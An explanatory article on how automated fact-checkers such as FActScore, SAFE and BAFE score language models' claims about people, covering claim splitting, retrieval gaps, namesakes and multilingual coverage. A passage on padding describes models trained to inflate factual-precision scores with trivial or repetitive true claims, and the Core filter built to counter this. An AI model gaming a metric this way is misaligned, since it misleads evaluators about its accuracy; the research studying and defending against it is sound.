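# How reliable are automated fact-checkers that score language models' claims about people?

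## How a machine checks claims about a person

An automated fact-checker for language models is a program that estimates how much of a model's writing is true. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, generates text by predicting what is likely to come next, and it can give a wrong birthplace or make up an award as fluently as it states a fact. Researchers call such false statements hallucinations. To count them in text about people, researchers usually prompt a model for short biographies. A second system then splits each biography into single statements, looks up evidence on each, and uses another language model to decide whether the evidence supports it. Researchers report the percentage of supported statements in their papers, and developers report it in the documents they publish alongside new models.

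The subject model is the language model being tested. The verifier is the whole checking pipeline, and the judge is the language model inside it that compares a claim with the evidence. The same model can be both judge and subject model, as o3 was in the tests that OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes.

### Why a program does the checking

Checking a biography by hand is slow. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid freelancers $15 to $25 an hour to check biographies written by three commercial systems, at about $4 per biography. The biographies averaged only 110 to 155 words, but each contained 26 to 41 separate pieces of information. Marking whole sentences true or false would have been quicker but much cruder, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

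The same researchers went on to score 6,500 biographies. Checking them by hand, at four dollars each, would have cost $26,000, and the labels would have been of little use for the next model, which makes different claims. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) put the cost of three automated verifiers at between 2 and 49 cents per response.

The 2023 prompts have stayed in use longer than the models they first tested. OpenAI used them to test GPT-5 in August 2025, and Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) used 495 of them in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, which compares training methods meant to make models more truthful.

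### One biography, four stages

Suppose a researcher gives a subject model the prompt that Min and colleagues used, "Tell me a bio of", followed by the name of Edda Karrolin, an invented architect. The model returns this:

> Edda Karrolin is a Norwegian architect. She was born in Bergen in 1951. She designed the Maritime Library in Tromsø and won the Halden Prize in 1988.

The verifier first splits the biography into atomic claims, each a short sentence carrying one piece of information. The FActScore program cuts the text into sentences and gives each one to a language model, along with worked examples of how to break a sentence down. Karrolin's three sentences yield six claims.

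Retrieval takes one claim at a time and returns a few passages that may be relevant to it. Min and colleagues used a copy of English Wikipedia from 1 April 2023 and split every page into passages of up to 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). For each claim, a search program picked the five most relevant passages from the person's page. If Karrolin's page has nine passages and the program ranks the one containing the sentence about the library seventh, the judge never receives that sentence.

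At the judgment stage, a model acting as judge receives the claim and its passages and returns a verdict. The prompt in FActScore joins the passages, the claim and the question "True or False?", and the program compares the probabilities the judge assigns to the two words. If a commercial model does not provide its probabilities, the program looks for the word "True" or "False" in the answer. Many verifiers use three verdicts: supported, when the evidence states the claim; refuted, when it contradicts the claim; and insufficient, when it does not settle the matter.

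| Atomic claim | Content of the retrieved passages | Verdict | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edda Karrolin is Norwegian. | "Norwegian architect" | Supported | True |
| Edda Karrolin is an architect. | "Norwegian architect" | Supported | True |
| Edda Karrolin was born in Bergen. | Birthplace: Bergen | Supported | True |
| Edda Karrolin was born in 1951. | Year of birth: 1954 | Refuted | False |
| Edda Karrolin designed the Maritime Library in Tromsø. | No mention of the library | Insufficient | True, and stated in the passage that retrieval missed |
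| Edda Karrolin won the Halden Prize in 1988. | On the prize's shortlist in 1988 | Supported, because the judge took the shortlist for a win | False |

Scoring turns the six verdicts into one number. The checker marked four of the six claims as supported, so the biography's factual precision is 4/6, or 67%. Its hallucination rate, the share of claims counted as errors, is 33% if the claim marked insufficient counts as an error and 17% if it does not.

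### The formula and its assumptions

Min and colleagues define the factual precision of a response $y$ as

$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_y|}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}_y}\mathbb{I}\,[\,\mathcal{C}\text{ supports }a\,]$$

where $\mathcal{A}_y$ is the list of atomic claims in the response, $|\mathcal{A}_y|$ is their number, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the knowledge source, meaning the body of text against which the claims are checked. The term $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the source supports the claim and 0 when it does not. The score of a subject model $\mathcal{M}$ is the average over a set of prompts $\mathcal{X}$, leaving out the prompts that the model declined to answer:

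$$\text{FActScore}(\mathcal{M})=\mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal{X}}\,[\,f(\mathcal{M}_x)\mid \mathcal{M}_x\text{ responds}\,]$$

Because the score is an average over biographies, a short biography counts as much as a long one. A model that writes one biography with 9 of 10 claims supported and another with 25 of 50 scores 70%, although the source supports only 34 of its 60 claims, or 57%. Omissions don't lower the score. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that has high precision even though it recounts her exclusion from the line of succession and never explains how she got back into it.

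The definition rests on three assumptions. One is that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim. Min and colleagues judged exceptions to be rare in biographies, but they traced about 70% of their annotators' disagreements to debatable claims. For example, two annotators disagreed over whether Wikipedia supports the claim that Gerhard Fischer is an inventor. His article had the word "inventor" in its title, but its text credited the first metal detector, the device he was known for, to Alexander Graham Bell.

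Another assumption is that all claims matter equally. Karrolin's wrong birth year takes one sixth off the model's score, and a false statement that she had been to prison would take off the same amount. The score therefore doesn't measure how much an error could harm the person described.

The remaining assumption is that pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap. Wikipedia's article on the Australian politician Tim Fischer contained a small conflict. The running text said he was ambassador to the Holy See from 2009 to 2012, but a table gave 2008 to 2012. Whether the judge supports or refutes a claim about the year he started then depends on which passage it receives.

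Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because together they meet these conditions well enough. Biographies consist largely of specific, objective statements, and they allow tests across nationalities, professions and degrees of fame. Wikipedia covers people fairly thoroughly and is reasonably consistent with itself. The researchers drew 183 people from Wikidata, a structured database linked to Wikipedia, and spread them across 20 categories that combined five levels of prominence with four world regions. All of them had Wikipedia pages, so the scores don't directly measure accuracy about people without one, a group that includes nearly everyone.

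### A fixed source or a live search

FActScore is a fixed-source verifier, meaning that its evidence comes from one body of text chosen in advance. Anybody with the same copy of Wikipedia can repeat the retrieval, but the verifier can fail to find support for a true claim. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a generated biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, which mentioned that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. The film's Wikipedia page confirms this, but a verifier confined to Flaherty's page marks the claim as unsupported because that page does not confirm it.

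Web-search verifiers look for evidence on the open web instead. Wei and colleagues built an early one, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), in 2024. It splits text into claims with a prompt adapted from FActScore, rewrites each claim so it makes sense on its own ("the film" becomes the film's title), and drops claims irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, a language model writes search queries, five by default, sends them to Google, and decides from the results whether the claim is supported.

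A later design, *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), dropped the separate rewriting and relevance steps. Its splitter uses neighbouring sentences to make each claim self-contained from the start, and the claim itself then serves as the Google query. The judge receives up to ten results, each with a title, a link and a short snippet rather than the full page. *VeriFastScore* (2025) reports that this simpler process still takes about 60 model and search calls and roughly 100 seconds for an average long-form response of 14 sentences and 23 claims.

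OpenAI's grader for GPT-5 lets the model that judges the claims also decide what to look up, instead of using a separate program for retrieval. The o3 model first lists the factual claims relevant to the prompt. Other instances of o3 then take the claims in batches of ten, along with the original prompt and response, browse the web, and mark each claim true, false or unsure.

Some verifiers combine the two approaches. Zhao and colleagues check each claim against a Wikipedia page and search Google only for claims the page does not support. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) score whole encyclopedia articles on people and other subjects. They use Wikipedia where it has an article and add a list of 133 vetted websites to cover subjects it omits. They chose the list over an open search to keep out low-quality pages. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) uses different sources for different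 texts, checking biographies against five pieces of Wikipedia evidence and another set of texts against Google results.

The designs differ in speed and cost. Zhao and colleagues found that FActScore took 40 seconds and cost 2 cents per response, while SAFE took almost 29 minutes and cost 49 cents when it ran one step at a time. Their combined method took about 7 minutes and cost 7 cents. A live search also makes a score harder to reproduce, because the pages and their ranking change. Even when two papers report factual precision on the same biographies, they may have checked the claims against quite different bodies of text.

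### Verdict against truth

Any verifier can be wrong about a claim in two ways. Comparing its verdicts with the truth, which in practice means labels from human checkers, gives a four-cell table. The numbers in the table are the counts for Karrolin's biography, with the insufficient verdict treated as an error.

| | Claim is correct | Claim is false or unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| **Verifier passes the claim** | Correct pass: *p* = 3 | False acceptance: *q* = 1 |
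| **Verifier marks an error** | False alarm: *r* = 1 | Correct catch: *s* = 1 |

A false acceptance is a false or unsupported claim that the verifier passes, such as the one about the Halden Prize. A false alarm is a correct claim that it marks as an error, such as the one about the library. The verifier passed one of the two false claims, so its false acceptance rate, *q*/(*q* + *s*), is 50%. It flagged one of the four correct claims, so its false alarm rate, *r*/(*p* + *r*), is 25%.

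Claim-level agreement is the share of claims on which the verifier and the human give the same verdict, (*p* + *s*)/*N*, where *N* is the number of claims. For Karrolin it is 4/6, or 67%. It can be computed only if both judge the same list of claims.

Aggregate error compares only the final scores. The verifier's score is (*p* + *q*)/*N* and the human score is (*p* + *r*)/*N*, so the gap is (*q* − *r*)/*N*. In this case the verifier got a third of the claims wrong, but its two mistakes cancelled out, so both scores are 67% and the gap is zero.

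Suppose a verifier makes ten false acceptances and ten false alarms in 100 claims. It agrees with humans 80% of the time, but its overall score is exactly right because its errors cancel out. A second verifier makes eight false acceptances and no false alarms, so it agrees with humans 92% of the time but its score is eight points too high. The first is better for measuring a model's average accuracy, while the second is better for finding particular false statements about a person because it makes fewer mistakes of both kinds. Min and colleagues also distinguish agreement on individual claims from error in the overall score and measure both, but the error rate of under 2% in their abstract refers to the overall score.

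The columns of the table also depend on which sources the human checkers may consult. Min and colleagues told theirs to use only Wikipedia, while Zhao and colleagues let theirs use the whole internet. If Karrolin's library had been documented in a Tromsø newspaper but not on Wikipedia, marking the claim as an error would have been a correct catch by Min and colleagues' standard and a false alarm by Zhao and colleagues'.

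## Splitting a biography into claims about the right person

The language model that splits a biography makes mistakes of its own, and they end up in the subject model's score.

### Cutting sentences into claims

In one worked example in FActScore's splitting prompt, Min and colleagues divide a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins into eight claims. Three of them overlap: he was the Command Module Pilot, he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11, and he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969. If a biography gave the wrong year, seven of the eight claims (88%) would still be correct. A splitter that kept the role, mission and year together would produce six claims, and five of them (83%) would be correct.

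Human experts revised the machine's claims before anyone labelled them. They split claims in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%, which suggests that the machine divided the text too finely about twice as often as too coarsely.

Either mistake can raise or lower the score. Four of Karrolin's six claims are true, so her biography's real precision is 67%. If the splitter keeps "Edda Karrolin was born in Bergen in 1951" as one claim, the wrong year makes the whole claim false, and precision drops to 3/5, or 60%. If the judge passes the claim because the birthplace matches, precision rises to 4/5, or 80%. *CREDENCE* (2026), which tests general fact-checking rather than biographies, also describes how strong support for two parts of a claim can outweigh evidence against a third. Splitting too finely gives some statements extra weight. If the false statement about the Halden Prize becomes two claims,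 one with the year and one without, only four of seven claims are true, or 57%.

A splitter can also omit claims or make them up. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence that calls Charles Babbage a French mathematician, philosopher and food critic. If the splitter extracts only "Charles Babbage was a mathematician", it leaves out the errors and the sentence gets a perfect score. If it adds that he was a dancer, the subject model's score falls because of a claim the splitter invented. The researchers ran six splitting methods on biographies of 500 people written by each of 12 models. Depending on the method, the average number of claims per biography that followed from the original sentences ranged from 20.0 to 42.3. The FActScore also changed with the method, even though the biographies stayed the same.

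### Replacing "she" with a name

"She wrote for the school's newspaper" is true of many people, so verifiers such as SAFE rewrite claims to specify who or what they are about. In *DnDScore*, Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) measured how much this matters by scoring the same biographies with the same judge and changing only how they prepared the claims.

| Preparation of the claims | Claims per biography | Average score |
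|---|---|---|
| Split only | 43.5 | 33.0% |
| Split, then rewritten | 43.5 | 46.0% |
| Rewritten, then split | 45.5 | 44.6% |
| One prompt for both steps: claims before rewriting | 36.0 | 35.9% |
| One prompt for both steps: claims after rewriting | 36.0 | 47.7% |

With the single prompt, rewriting the same 36 claims raised the score by almost 12 points. About 16% of the verdicts changed from false to true and 3% from true to false. Nearly half of the changes to true involved replacing a pronoun. The judge was a small model from 2023, and a stronger one might handle pronouns better. The researchers compared the scores only with one another, not with human labels, so a higher score isn't necessarily more accurate.

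Rewriting a claim to add context can expose an error or introduce one. The judge accepted the claim that "the sitcom" featured Matthew Perry as a lead actor, but rejected it once the rewritten version named the sitcom as *The Matt Payne Show*. "He began his wrestling career" was true of the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera, but the rewritten version gave him another wrestler's name as an alias, and the judge rejected it. Wanner and colleagues propose giving the judge both versions and asking it to verify only the original, using the rewritten version as context. With that method, the judge accepted the claim about Fuerza Guerrera.

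A name may not be enough to identify someone. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer. A claim that "Ann Jansson" won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships can look true if nothing specifies which Ann Jansson it refers to. Adding "the Swedish footballer" solves this. Adding her date of birth and club as well would require the evidence to confirm those details, and many documents about her won't mention them.

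To test how too much detail affects verdicts, the same researchers rewrote claims from ChatGPT answers on many subjects. They had a model write evidence that supported the original claim but left out a detail found only in the rewritten version. With SAFE's rewriting prompt, 3.9% of all claims changed from supported to unsupported, compared with 13.4% with a simpler prompt. After checking these cases by hand, the researchers estimated that excess detail could cause problems for about 6% of claims on average.

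Gunjal and Durrett's method first uses a language model to check whether several people share the name and, if so, which trait would tell them apart. The model then adds only that trait to the claim. This relies on the model having information about the namesakes, which is less likely when they are private individuals.

### Claims that depend on a false one

A biography of the actor Brad Johnson might state that his debut film was *Always*, which Steven Spielberg directed and released in 1989. His debut was actually *Nam Angels*. A splitter turns the sentence into three claims, and the two about the director and year of *Always* are true. A verifier that finds evidence for both gives the sentence 67%. Min and colleagues told their annotators to mark both as irrelevant because they have nothing to do with Johnson's actual debut, so by their standard the sentence scores zero.

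Splitting can also break the link between two true statements. The annotators' instructions include an example sentence in which Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry while she was at Sorbonne University. The claim "Marie Curie was in Sorbonne University" should pass only if she was there when she won. Human annotators saw the whole sentence, but the automated judge receives only the claim.

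Other irrelevant claims have nothing to do with the person in the prompt. When asked about John Estes, one system described William Estes, an actor in the police drama *Blue Bloods*. About a quarter of responses from PerplexityAI, an early search-assisted system, contained such claims, compared with about 1% for ChatGPT. PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the question.

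The human scores that Min and colleagues published count irrelevant claims as errors. Leaving them out would raise PerplexityAI's score from 71.5% to roughly 85% and ChatGPT's from 58.3% to roughly 65%. The automated FActScore judge has no label for irrelevant claims, so a true but irrelevant claim can count in the model's favour. SAFE and OpenAI's grader try to avoid this by leaving irrelevant claims out.

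Opinions raise a similar problem. Of 30 unsupported claims that Min and colleagues sampled from PerplexityAI's biographies, five were subjective, including praise for Chadwick Boseman copied from a journalist. VERISCORE extracts only verifiable claims, which should keep most praise out of the count. But a splitter that mistakes a factual claim for an opinion leaves it out of the score, whether it is true or false.

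### Padding a biography with trivial claims

Because precision is a percentage, a model can raise it by adding statements almost certain to be true. Suppose a biography contains ten claims, five of them true. Adding ten true claims such as "she is a person" and "she is known for her work" raises its precision from 50% to 75% without correcting any of the five false ones.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, wrote deliberately uninformative and repetitive biographies of five people, used them as examples to generate many more, and trained two models on the results. Ordinary biographies by Mistral-7B, a small open model, scored 54.0% on FActScore. After training, its uninformative biographies scored 83.0% and its repetitive ones 78.0%. GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, reached 82.2% with uninformative text. On SAFE, which checks claims using web search, Mistral's score still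 rose from 61.7% to 84.8%.

Their remedy, also called Core, filters the claims before the judge receives them. It gives each claim $c$ a weight based on how surprising it is:

$$w(c)=\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\,-\log p(c\mid h)$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is a list of statements true of almost anyone with a biography, such as "X is a person" or "X is famous", and $p(c\mid h)$ is a model's estimate of the probability of claim $c$ given statement $h$. A claim with probability 0.99 has a weight of about 0.01, while one with probability 0.01 has a weight of about 4.6. Core then selects the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim follows from another. For Michael Collins, it would keep the claim that names his role, the mission and the year, and drop the two shorter versions.

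With Core, Mistral's ordinary biographies scored 49.6%, its uninformative ones 36.2% and its repetitive ones 21.9%. GPT-2's uninformative biographies fell below 1%. The filter uses other models to determine whether one claim follows from another, so it also makes errors.

Padding seems to matter much less when nobody is trying to exploit the score. When Wanner and colleagues applied Core to the ordinary biographies in their *DnDScore* experiments, it removed almost half of the claims produced by plain splitting, but the average score fell only from 33.0% to 32.3%. The score fell further, from 44.6% to 40.9%, when they had rewritten sentences before splitting them, because rewriting repeats background information. In a biography of Dr. Dre, for example, several claims amounted to "Dr. Dre was a rapper". The danger is greatest when developers train a model to raise its factual precision, since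 padding is an easy way to do so.

VERISCORE adds a measure of recall. *VeriFastScore* explains that this measure compares the number of verifiable claims in a response with the median across models' responses. This discourages models from writing very little to avoid errors. It doesn't by itself stop them from repeating true claims, since repetition raises the count.

### Two people with one name

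Every claim in a biography can be true even though the person it describes never existed. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked the open model Llama-13b-chat for a biography of Dick Hanley. It wrote that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to a man in American football, but the text presents them as one person. Wikipedia supports each claim for one Hanley or the other, so the biography's FActScore is 100%.

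Rewriting "he" as "Dick Hanley" doesn't help, because both men have that name. Standard FActScore reduces such errors by searching only one person's page, if it has the right page. Its usual test names also avoid the problem, because each leads to a single Wikipedia page. Jiang and colleagues applied the same filter when they built a larger set of biographies. Scores on such sets are therefore weak evidence of how models handle common names.

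Chiang and Lee collected 500 ambiguous names from Wikipedia, each shared by 4.6 entries on average. They gave each subject model a name and five Wikipedia passages, which could concern different people, and asked for a biography based on them. To score the results they designed D-FActScore, which groups claims by person before checking them:

$$\text{D-FS}(y)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_y|}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}_{y,i}}\mathbb{I}\,[\,\mathcal{C}_i^*\text{ supports }a\,]$$

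Here, $\mathcal{A}_{y,i}$ is the group of claims that a reader would take to be about the $i$-th person in the text, $N$ is the number of such people, and $\mathcal{C}_i^*$ is the Wikipedia page of the real person who best matches the group. Suppose ten claims appear to describe one Dick Hanley, but six come only from the swimmer's page and four only from the other man's. The biography scores 100% on FActScore and 60% on D-FActScore.

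For the human evaluation, GPT-3.5 split 300 biographies into about 21 claims each. Annotators first read the text without using outside knowledge and counted how many people it seemed to describe. They then linked each person to a Wikipedia page and checked every claim about that person against that page alone. When two annotators labelled the same biographies, they agreed on the number of people 90% to 100% of the time and on the claim labels 74% to 85% of the time, depending on the subject model.

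| Subject model | FActScore, human | D-FActScore, human | D-FActScore, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 96.3% |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 86.4% |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9% | 83.2% | 88.5% |

Llama scores higher than Tulu on the human FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee found that Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, while Tulu was better at distinguishing between people with the same name. ChatGPT often wrote separate biographies for the different people. The tests used 2023 models and deliberately confusing material, so the figures don't show how often current models merge namesakes.

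The automated version uses GPT-3.5 to group the claims. It then compares each group with the pages of the people in the five passages and links it to the page that supports the most claims. It ranks the three models in the same order as the human annotators do, but its scores are 4 to 8 points too high. For Llama, the gap between the two measures is 16 points with human annotation but only 9 with the automated version.

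This way of linking also means that D-FActScore can give 100% to an accurate description of a different John Stewart from the one the user meant. That is reasonable when the prompt contains only a name, but less so when the user has said which person they mean. Wikipedia makes the task easier by giving each person a separate page. On the open web, as Chiang and Lee point out, a verifier would first have to work out whether a LinkedIn profile and a list of academic papers belong to the same person.

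### Changing only the splitter

Replacing the splitter can have little effect on the score. When Jiang and colleagues scored the same Mistral biographies with the same judge, the original FActScore splitting prompt gave 54.0% and a prompt designed to produce finer claims gave 53.9%. Chiang and Lee replaced GPT-3.5 with ChatGPT for both splitting and grouping. FActScore changed by less than one point for each of the three subject models, but D-FActScore for ChatGPT's biographies fell from 96.3% to 92.8%, close to the human score. These changes are all much smaller than the 12 points that rewriting added in the *DnDScore* experiments. *MedScore* (2025) also compares splitters while keeping the verification method fixed, but for medical answers.

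More recent open models differ considerably in how well they split biographies. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) compared the claims from four of them with FActScore's human-corrected claims, scoring similarity in meaning, with 1 for a perfect match. Gemma scored 0.87, Olmo 0.86, Llama 3.1 0.81 and Qwen 0.62. Qwen's score was lower partly because it included explanations of its reasoning. The measure matches each machine-written claim to the closest human one, so claims that a model left out may not lower its score.

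With Olmo as splitter and Gemma as judge, GPT-4's biographies scored 50.1%, compared with 73.1% in the original FActScore setup with ChatGPT as judge. Both setups ranked the ten subject models in the same order. Lage and Ostermann changed the splitter and the judge together, so their result doesn't show how much of the 23-point drop came from splitting.

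## Finding evidence about a person, and failing to find it

Even a clearly worded claim about the right person can get the wrong verdict if retrieval doesn't supply the right sentence.

### From a Wikipedia page to five passages

FActScore searches only the Wikipedia article on the person in the prompt. A retrieval model called GTR converts the claim and each passage in the article into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. It then ranks the passages by how closely their numbers match the claim's, and the judge receives the top five.

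Five passages of up to 256 tokens each (a little under 200 words) may cover a minor actor's whole article. A head of state's article might be 20,000 tokens long, or nearly 80 passages, so the judge would receive about 6% of it for any one claim.

When Min and colleagues replaced GTR with a larger version or with BM25, an older method that matches words rather than meanings, the verifier's score for classifying individual claims changed by less than one point. Supplying more passages makes a bigger difference. In *An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore*, Kim, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) tested biographies in Spanish, Arabic and Bengali and gave the same judge 20 passages from the person's page instead of 8. The judge's accuracy rose by 2 to 4.5 points in Spanish and Arabic and by 8.5 to 10.6 points in Bengali, so the shorter list must have left out useful passages.

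### Searching the web instead

A web-search verifier has no page to start from, so it has to write a query. A poor query can miss evidence that is easy to find. Google then ranks the results, and the verifier keeps only the first few.

Zhao and colleagues report that SAFE keeps three results from each of its five queries and gives the judge only the snippets, the short extracts under each link. Their combined method, BAFE (Bi-Level Atomic Fact Evaluation), sends one query and keeps five results with their titles. It also deletes Google's notes about search words missing from a page, because these notes often misled the judge.

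More queries don't necessarily bring more evidence. *City of God*, the film that made the Brazilian actor Jonathan Haagensen widely known, received four Academy Award nominations. When SAFE checked this, its searches kept returning the same snippet, "75 wins & 50 nominations", which is a total for all awards. The judge treated the 50 as Academy Award nominations and reached the wrong verdict. BAFE's single query returned a Wikipedia snippet with the correct number.

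### Four ways to miss the evidence

The Gasalla example in this table comes from Zhao and colleagues, and the others come from Min and colleagues.

| Failure | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence exists, but retrieval misses it | Several paragraphs of Antonio Gasalla's Wikipedia page show that the Argentine actor appeared in many plays. SAFE's snippets didn't include them. | Supply more passages or the whole page |
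| The evidence is on another page | Zamfir Arbore worked for *Românul*. Wikipedia mentions this on the *Românul* page but not on his. | Search the whole encyclopedia |
| The source doesn't contain the evidence | Hibo Wardere published a memoir, *Cut*. Google Books lists it, but Wikipedia didn't mention it. | Add other sources |
| The evidence concerns someone else | Carlos Alfonso and Carlos J. Alfonso are different people. | Establish who the page is about before using it |

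Human checkers make some of the same mistakes. An annotator marked the claim about Arbore as unsupported, apparently after looking only at Arbore's own page. Another missed that the cricketer Jack Leach bats left-handed, which was in a table on the England team's Wikipedia page. Min and colleagues traced 5% of the disagreements between their annotators to confusion between two people or things, as with the two Alfonsos.

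If the relevant passage is missing, a fact-checker can wrongly flag a true claim, although some judge models rely on what they learned in training and pass the claim anyway. A passage about another person with the same name is more dangerous because it looks like real evidence and can contradict a true claim or support a false one.

### Proving that she wasn't in the film

One biography stated that the actress Julia Faye appeared in *Cleopatra* (1934). Wikipedia has no sentence stating that she didn't, so to reject the claim, Min and colleagues had to confirm that her page didn't mention the film and that the film's page didn't mention her.

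A verifier that reads five passages can't reliably refute a claim that an actress appeared in a film. One passage that mentions her role would be enough to support the claim, but if none of the five mentions it, another passage still might. To refute the claim, the verifier needs a complete filmography or cast list, and some indication that it is complete. In Min and colleagues' sample of 30 unsupported PerplexityAI claims, 13 contradicted a single sentence, and another 7 were errors that the researchers could identify only by reading a whole page.

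An omission from a person's page is also stronger evidence against some claims than others. PerplexityAI wrote that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to various charities, and his page didn't mention it. Encyclopedia editors try to list an actor's films, but not every donation.

Suppose half of the claims about an actor's films and half of the claims about donations are true, and Wikipedia never confirms a false one. If Wikipedia lists 95% of the actor's films, a claim about an unlisted film has about a 5% chance of being true. If it mentions only 30% of donations, a claim about an unmentioned donation has a 41% chance of being true. A missing mention is therefore much stronger evidence against a film claim than against a donation claim, which matters when researchers decide how a fact-checker should score claims it finds no evidence for.

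### Two samples of 30

Min and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts from a version of FActScore that used ChatGPT as judge. In 21 cases (70%), the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence for or against the claim. In 5 (17%), other passages caused the error, and the judge gave the correct verdict when it received only the right one. Two claims depended on missing context, one verdict was wrong even with the right passage, and in one case the human label was wrong.

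Missing evidence therefore caused errors much more often than misreading did in this sample. With only 30 cases, the true share could plausibly be between about 52% and 83%. The 70% also includes both passages that the search missed and claims that no single passage could settle, such as the one about Julia Faye. A better ranking program would help only with the missed passages.

The other sample, which concerned Wikipedia's coverage, contained 30 claims that annotators had marked as unsupported. The claims came from ChatGPT's biographies of rare and very rare people, meaning those whom Wikipedia seldom mentions and whose pages few people read. The researchers searched the whole web and found support for three of the claims, including the one about Wardere's memoir.

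Three in 30 is 10%, but the true figure could plausibly be from about 3% to 26%. Even at the high end, ChatGPT would have made up far more about obscure people than about famous ones. Its human-labelled score fell from 80% for the most prominent group to 16% for the least prominent. If 10% of the unsupported claims about the least prominent group were actually true, that group's score would rise to about 24%. If 26% were true, it would rise to about 38%.

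Min and colleagues studied only English biographies. Kim and colleagues had native speakers label Spanish, Arabic and Bengali biographies twice, first using one Wikipedia page and then using all of Wikipedia in that language, to measure how much evidence is on other pages. The wider search raised the scores by 1.8 to 4.0 points, depending on the language and subject model.

### The test on 786 claims

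Zhao and colleagues compared three verifiers on 786 claims from 18 biographies by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Three university students labelled every claim after 40 minutes of training and a practice round of 50 claims. They could use the whole internet, and their majority vote counted as correct. All three students agreed on 685 claims, or 87%.

| Verifier | Evidence | Agreement with the majority vote | Matching verdicts |
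|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One Wikipedia page | 69.97% | 550 |
| SAFE | Google snippets | 84.48% | 664 |
| BAFE | One Wikipedia page, then Google | 89.31% | 702 |

Zhao and colleagues attribute FActScore's low agreement "primarily" to its limited coverage, but they don't say how much of its 19-point gap with BAFE this explains. Their design can't separate the causes, because BAFE's Google step also rewrites the claim to make sense on its own and uses a different judge (GPT-4o mini instead of Llama). "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" might pass because the rewritten version names the film, because Google finds another page, or because GPT-4o mini is a better judge. In the *DnDScore* experiments, rewriting alone changed many verdicts.

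BAFE's second step can also change a verdict from unsupported to supported, but never the reverse. This corrects false alarms but can also lead the checker to wrongly accept claims. Agreement rises as long as the step corrects more verdicts than it makes wrong.

Coverage explains even less of the 5-point gap between BAFE and SAFE, since both can search the web. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a Wikipedia page gives the judge more context than isolated snippets, and that SAFE's repeated searches add duplicates and noise. Gasalla and *City of God* fit this explanation, but two examples aren't enough to tell how much of the gap it accounts for.

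The test may also have favoured BAFE, because the annotators' instructions named its two sources, Wikipedia and Google results, as examples of reliable sources. With only 18 biographies, a few unusual people could shift the results noticeably, because outcomes for claims about the same person tend to be similar.

### Biographies in other languages

Kim and colleagues isolated the effect of coverage more cleanly. They used biographies of 32 people in each of three languages, including international and local figures, some well known and some not. Native speakers checked the claims against one Wikipedia page in their language and then against the whole internet. The claims and the human checkers stayed the same, so any change in the score came from the evidence. The researchers also ran an automated verifier with Gemini Pro as judge. The table gives the share of claims found to be supported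 under each method.

| Language and subject model | Humans, one page | Humans, internet | Judge, 8 passages | Judge, Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, Gemini Pro | 75.3% | 82.9% | 63.3% | 81.5% |
| Spanish, GPT-4 | 88.4% | 97.3% | 72.8% | 90.3% |
| Arabic, Gemini Pro | 60.9% | 69.2% | 56.4% | 72.3% |
| Arabic, GPT-4 | 81.9% | 90.5% | 73.7% | 87.7% |
| Bengali, Gemini Pro | 57.8% | 82.0% | 43.8% | 75.6% |
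| Bengali, GPT-4 | 61.2% | 97.5% | 53.0% | 88.0% |

GPT-4's accuracy is almost the same in Bengali and Spanish when its claims are checked against the whole internet, but it seems to make far more mistakes in Bengali when the only evidence is one Wikipedia page. In Bengali, GPT-4 leads Gemini by more than 15 points with the internet as evidence, but by only 3 with the single page. The models scored here are from 2023, but a source with too little information would distort the scores of newer models in the same way.

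The best edition of Wikipedia depends on the person. Kim and colleagues found that the Spanish and Arabic editions were better than the English one for well-known local figures, while the English edition was better for less famous international ones. The Bengali edition was worse than the English one for every group. Even the English edition was less reliable for people from the Bengali-speaking world than for international figures.

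Retrieval also gets harder. Using translated claims and pages, the researchers tested how often a multilingual search program found the passage that FActScore's original English program had ranked first. The passage was among its top five 86% of the time in English and 52% in Bengali.

*Multi-FAct* (Shafayat, Kim and colleagues, 2024) linked the problem to article length. The researchers translated Wikipedia articles from eight languages into English and used them to check claims about people from FActScore's human-labelled set. The scores were close to the human ones with English Wikipedia and furthest from them with Bengali, Korean, Chinese and Arabic articles. Longer articles gave smaller errors. Combining several European editions brought the error close to zero, but this doesn't help someone whose only article is short. The researchers also note that many local politicians have no English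 article.

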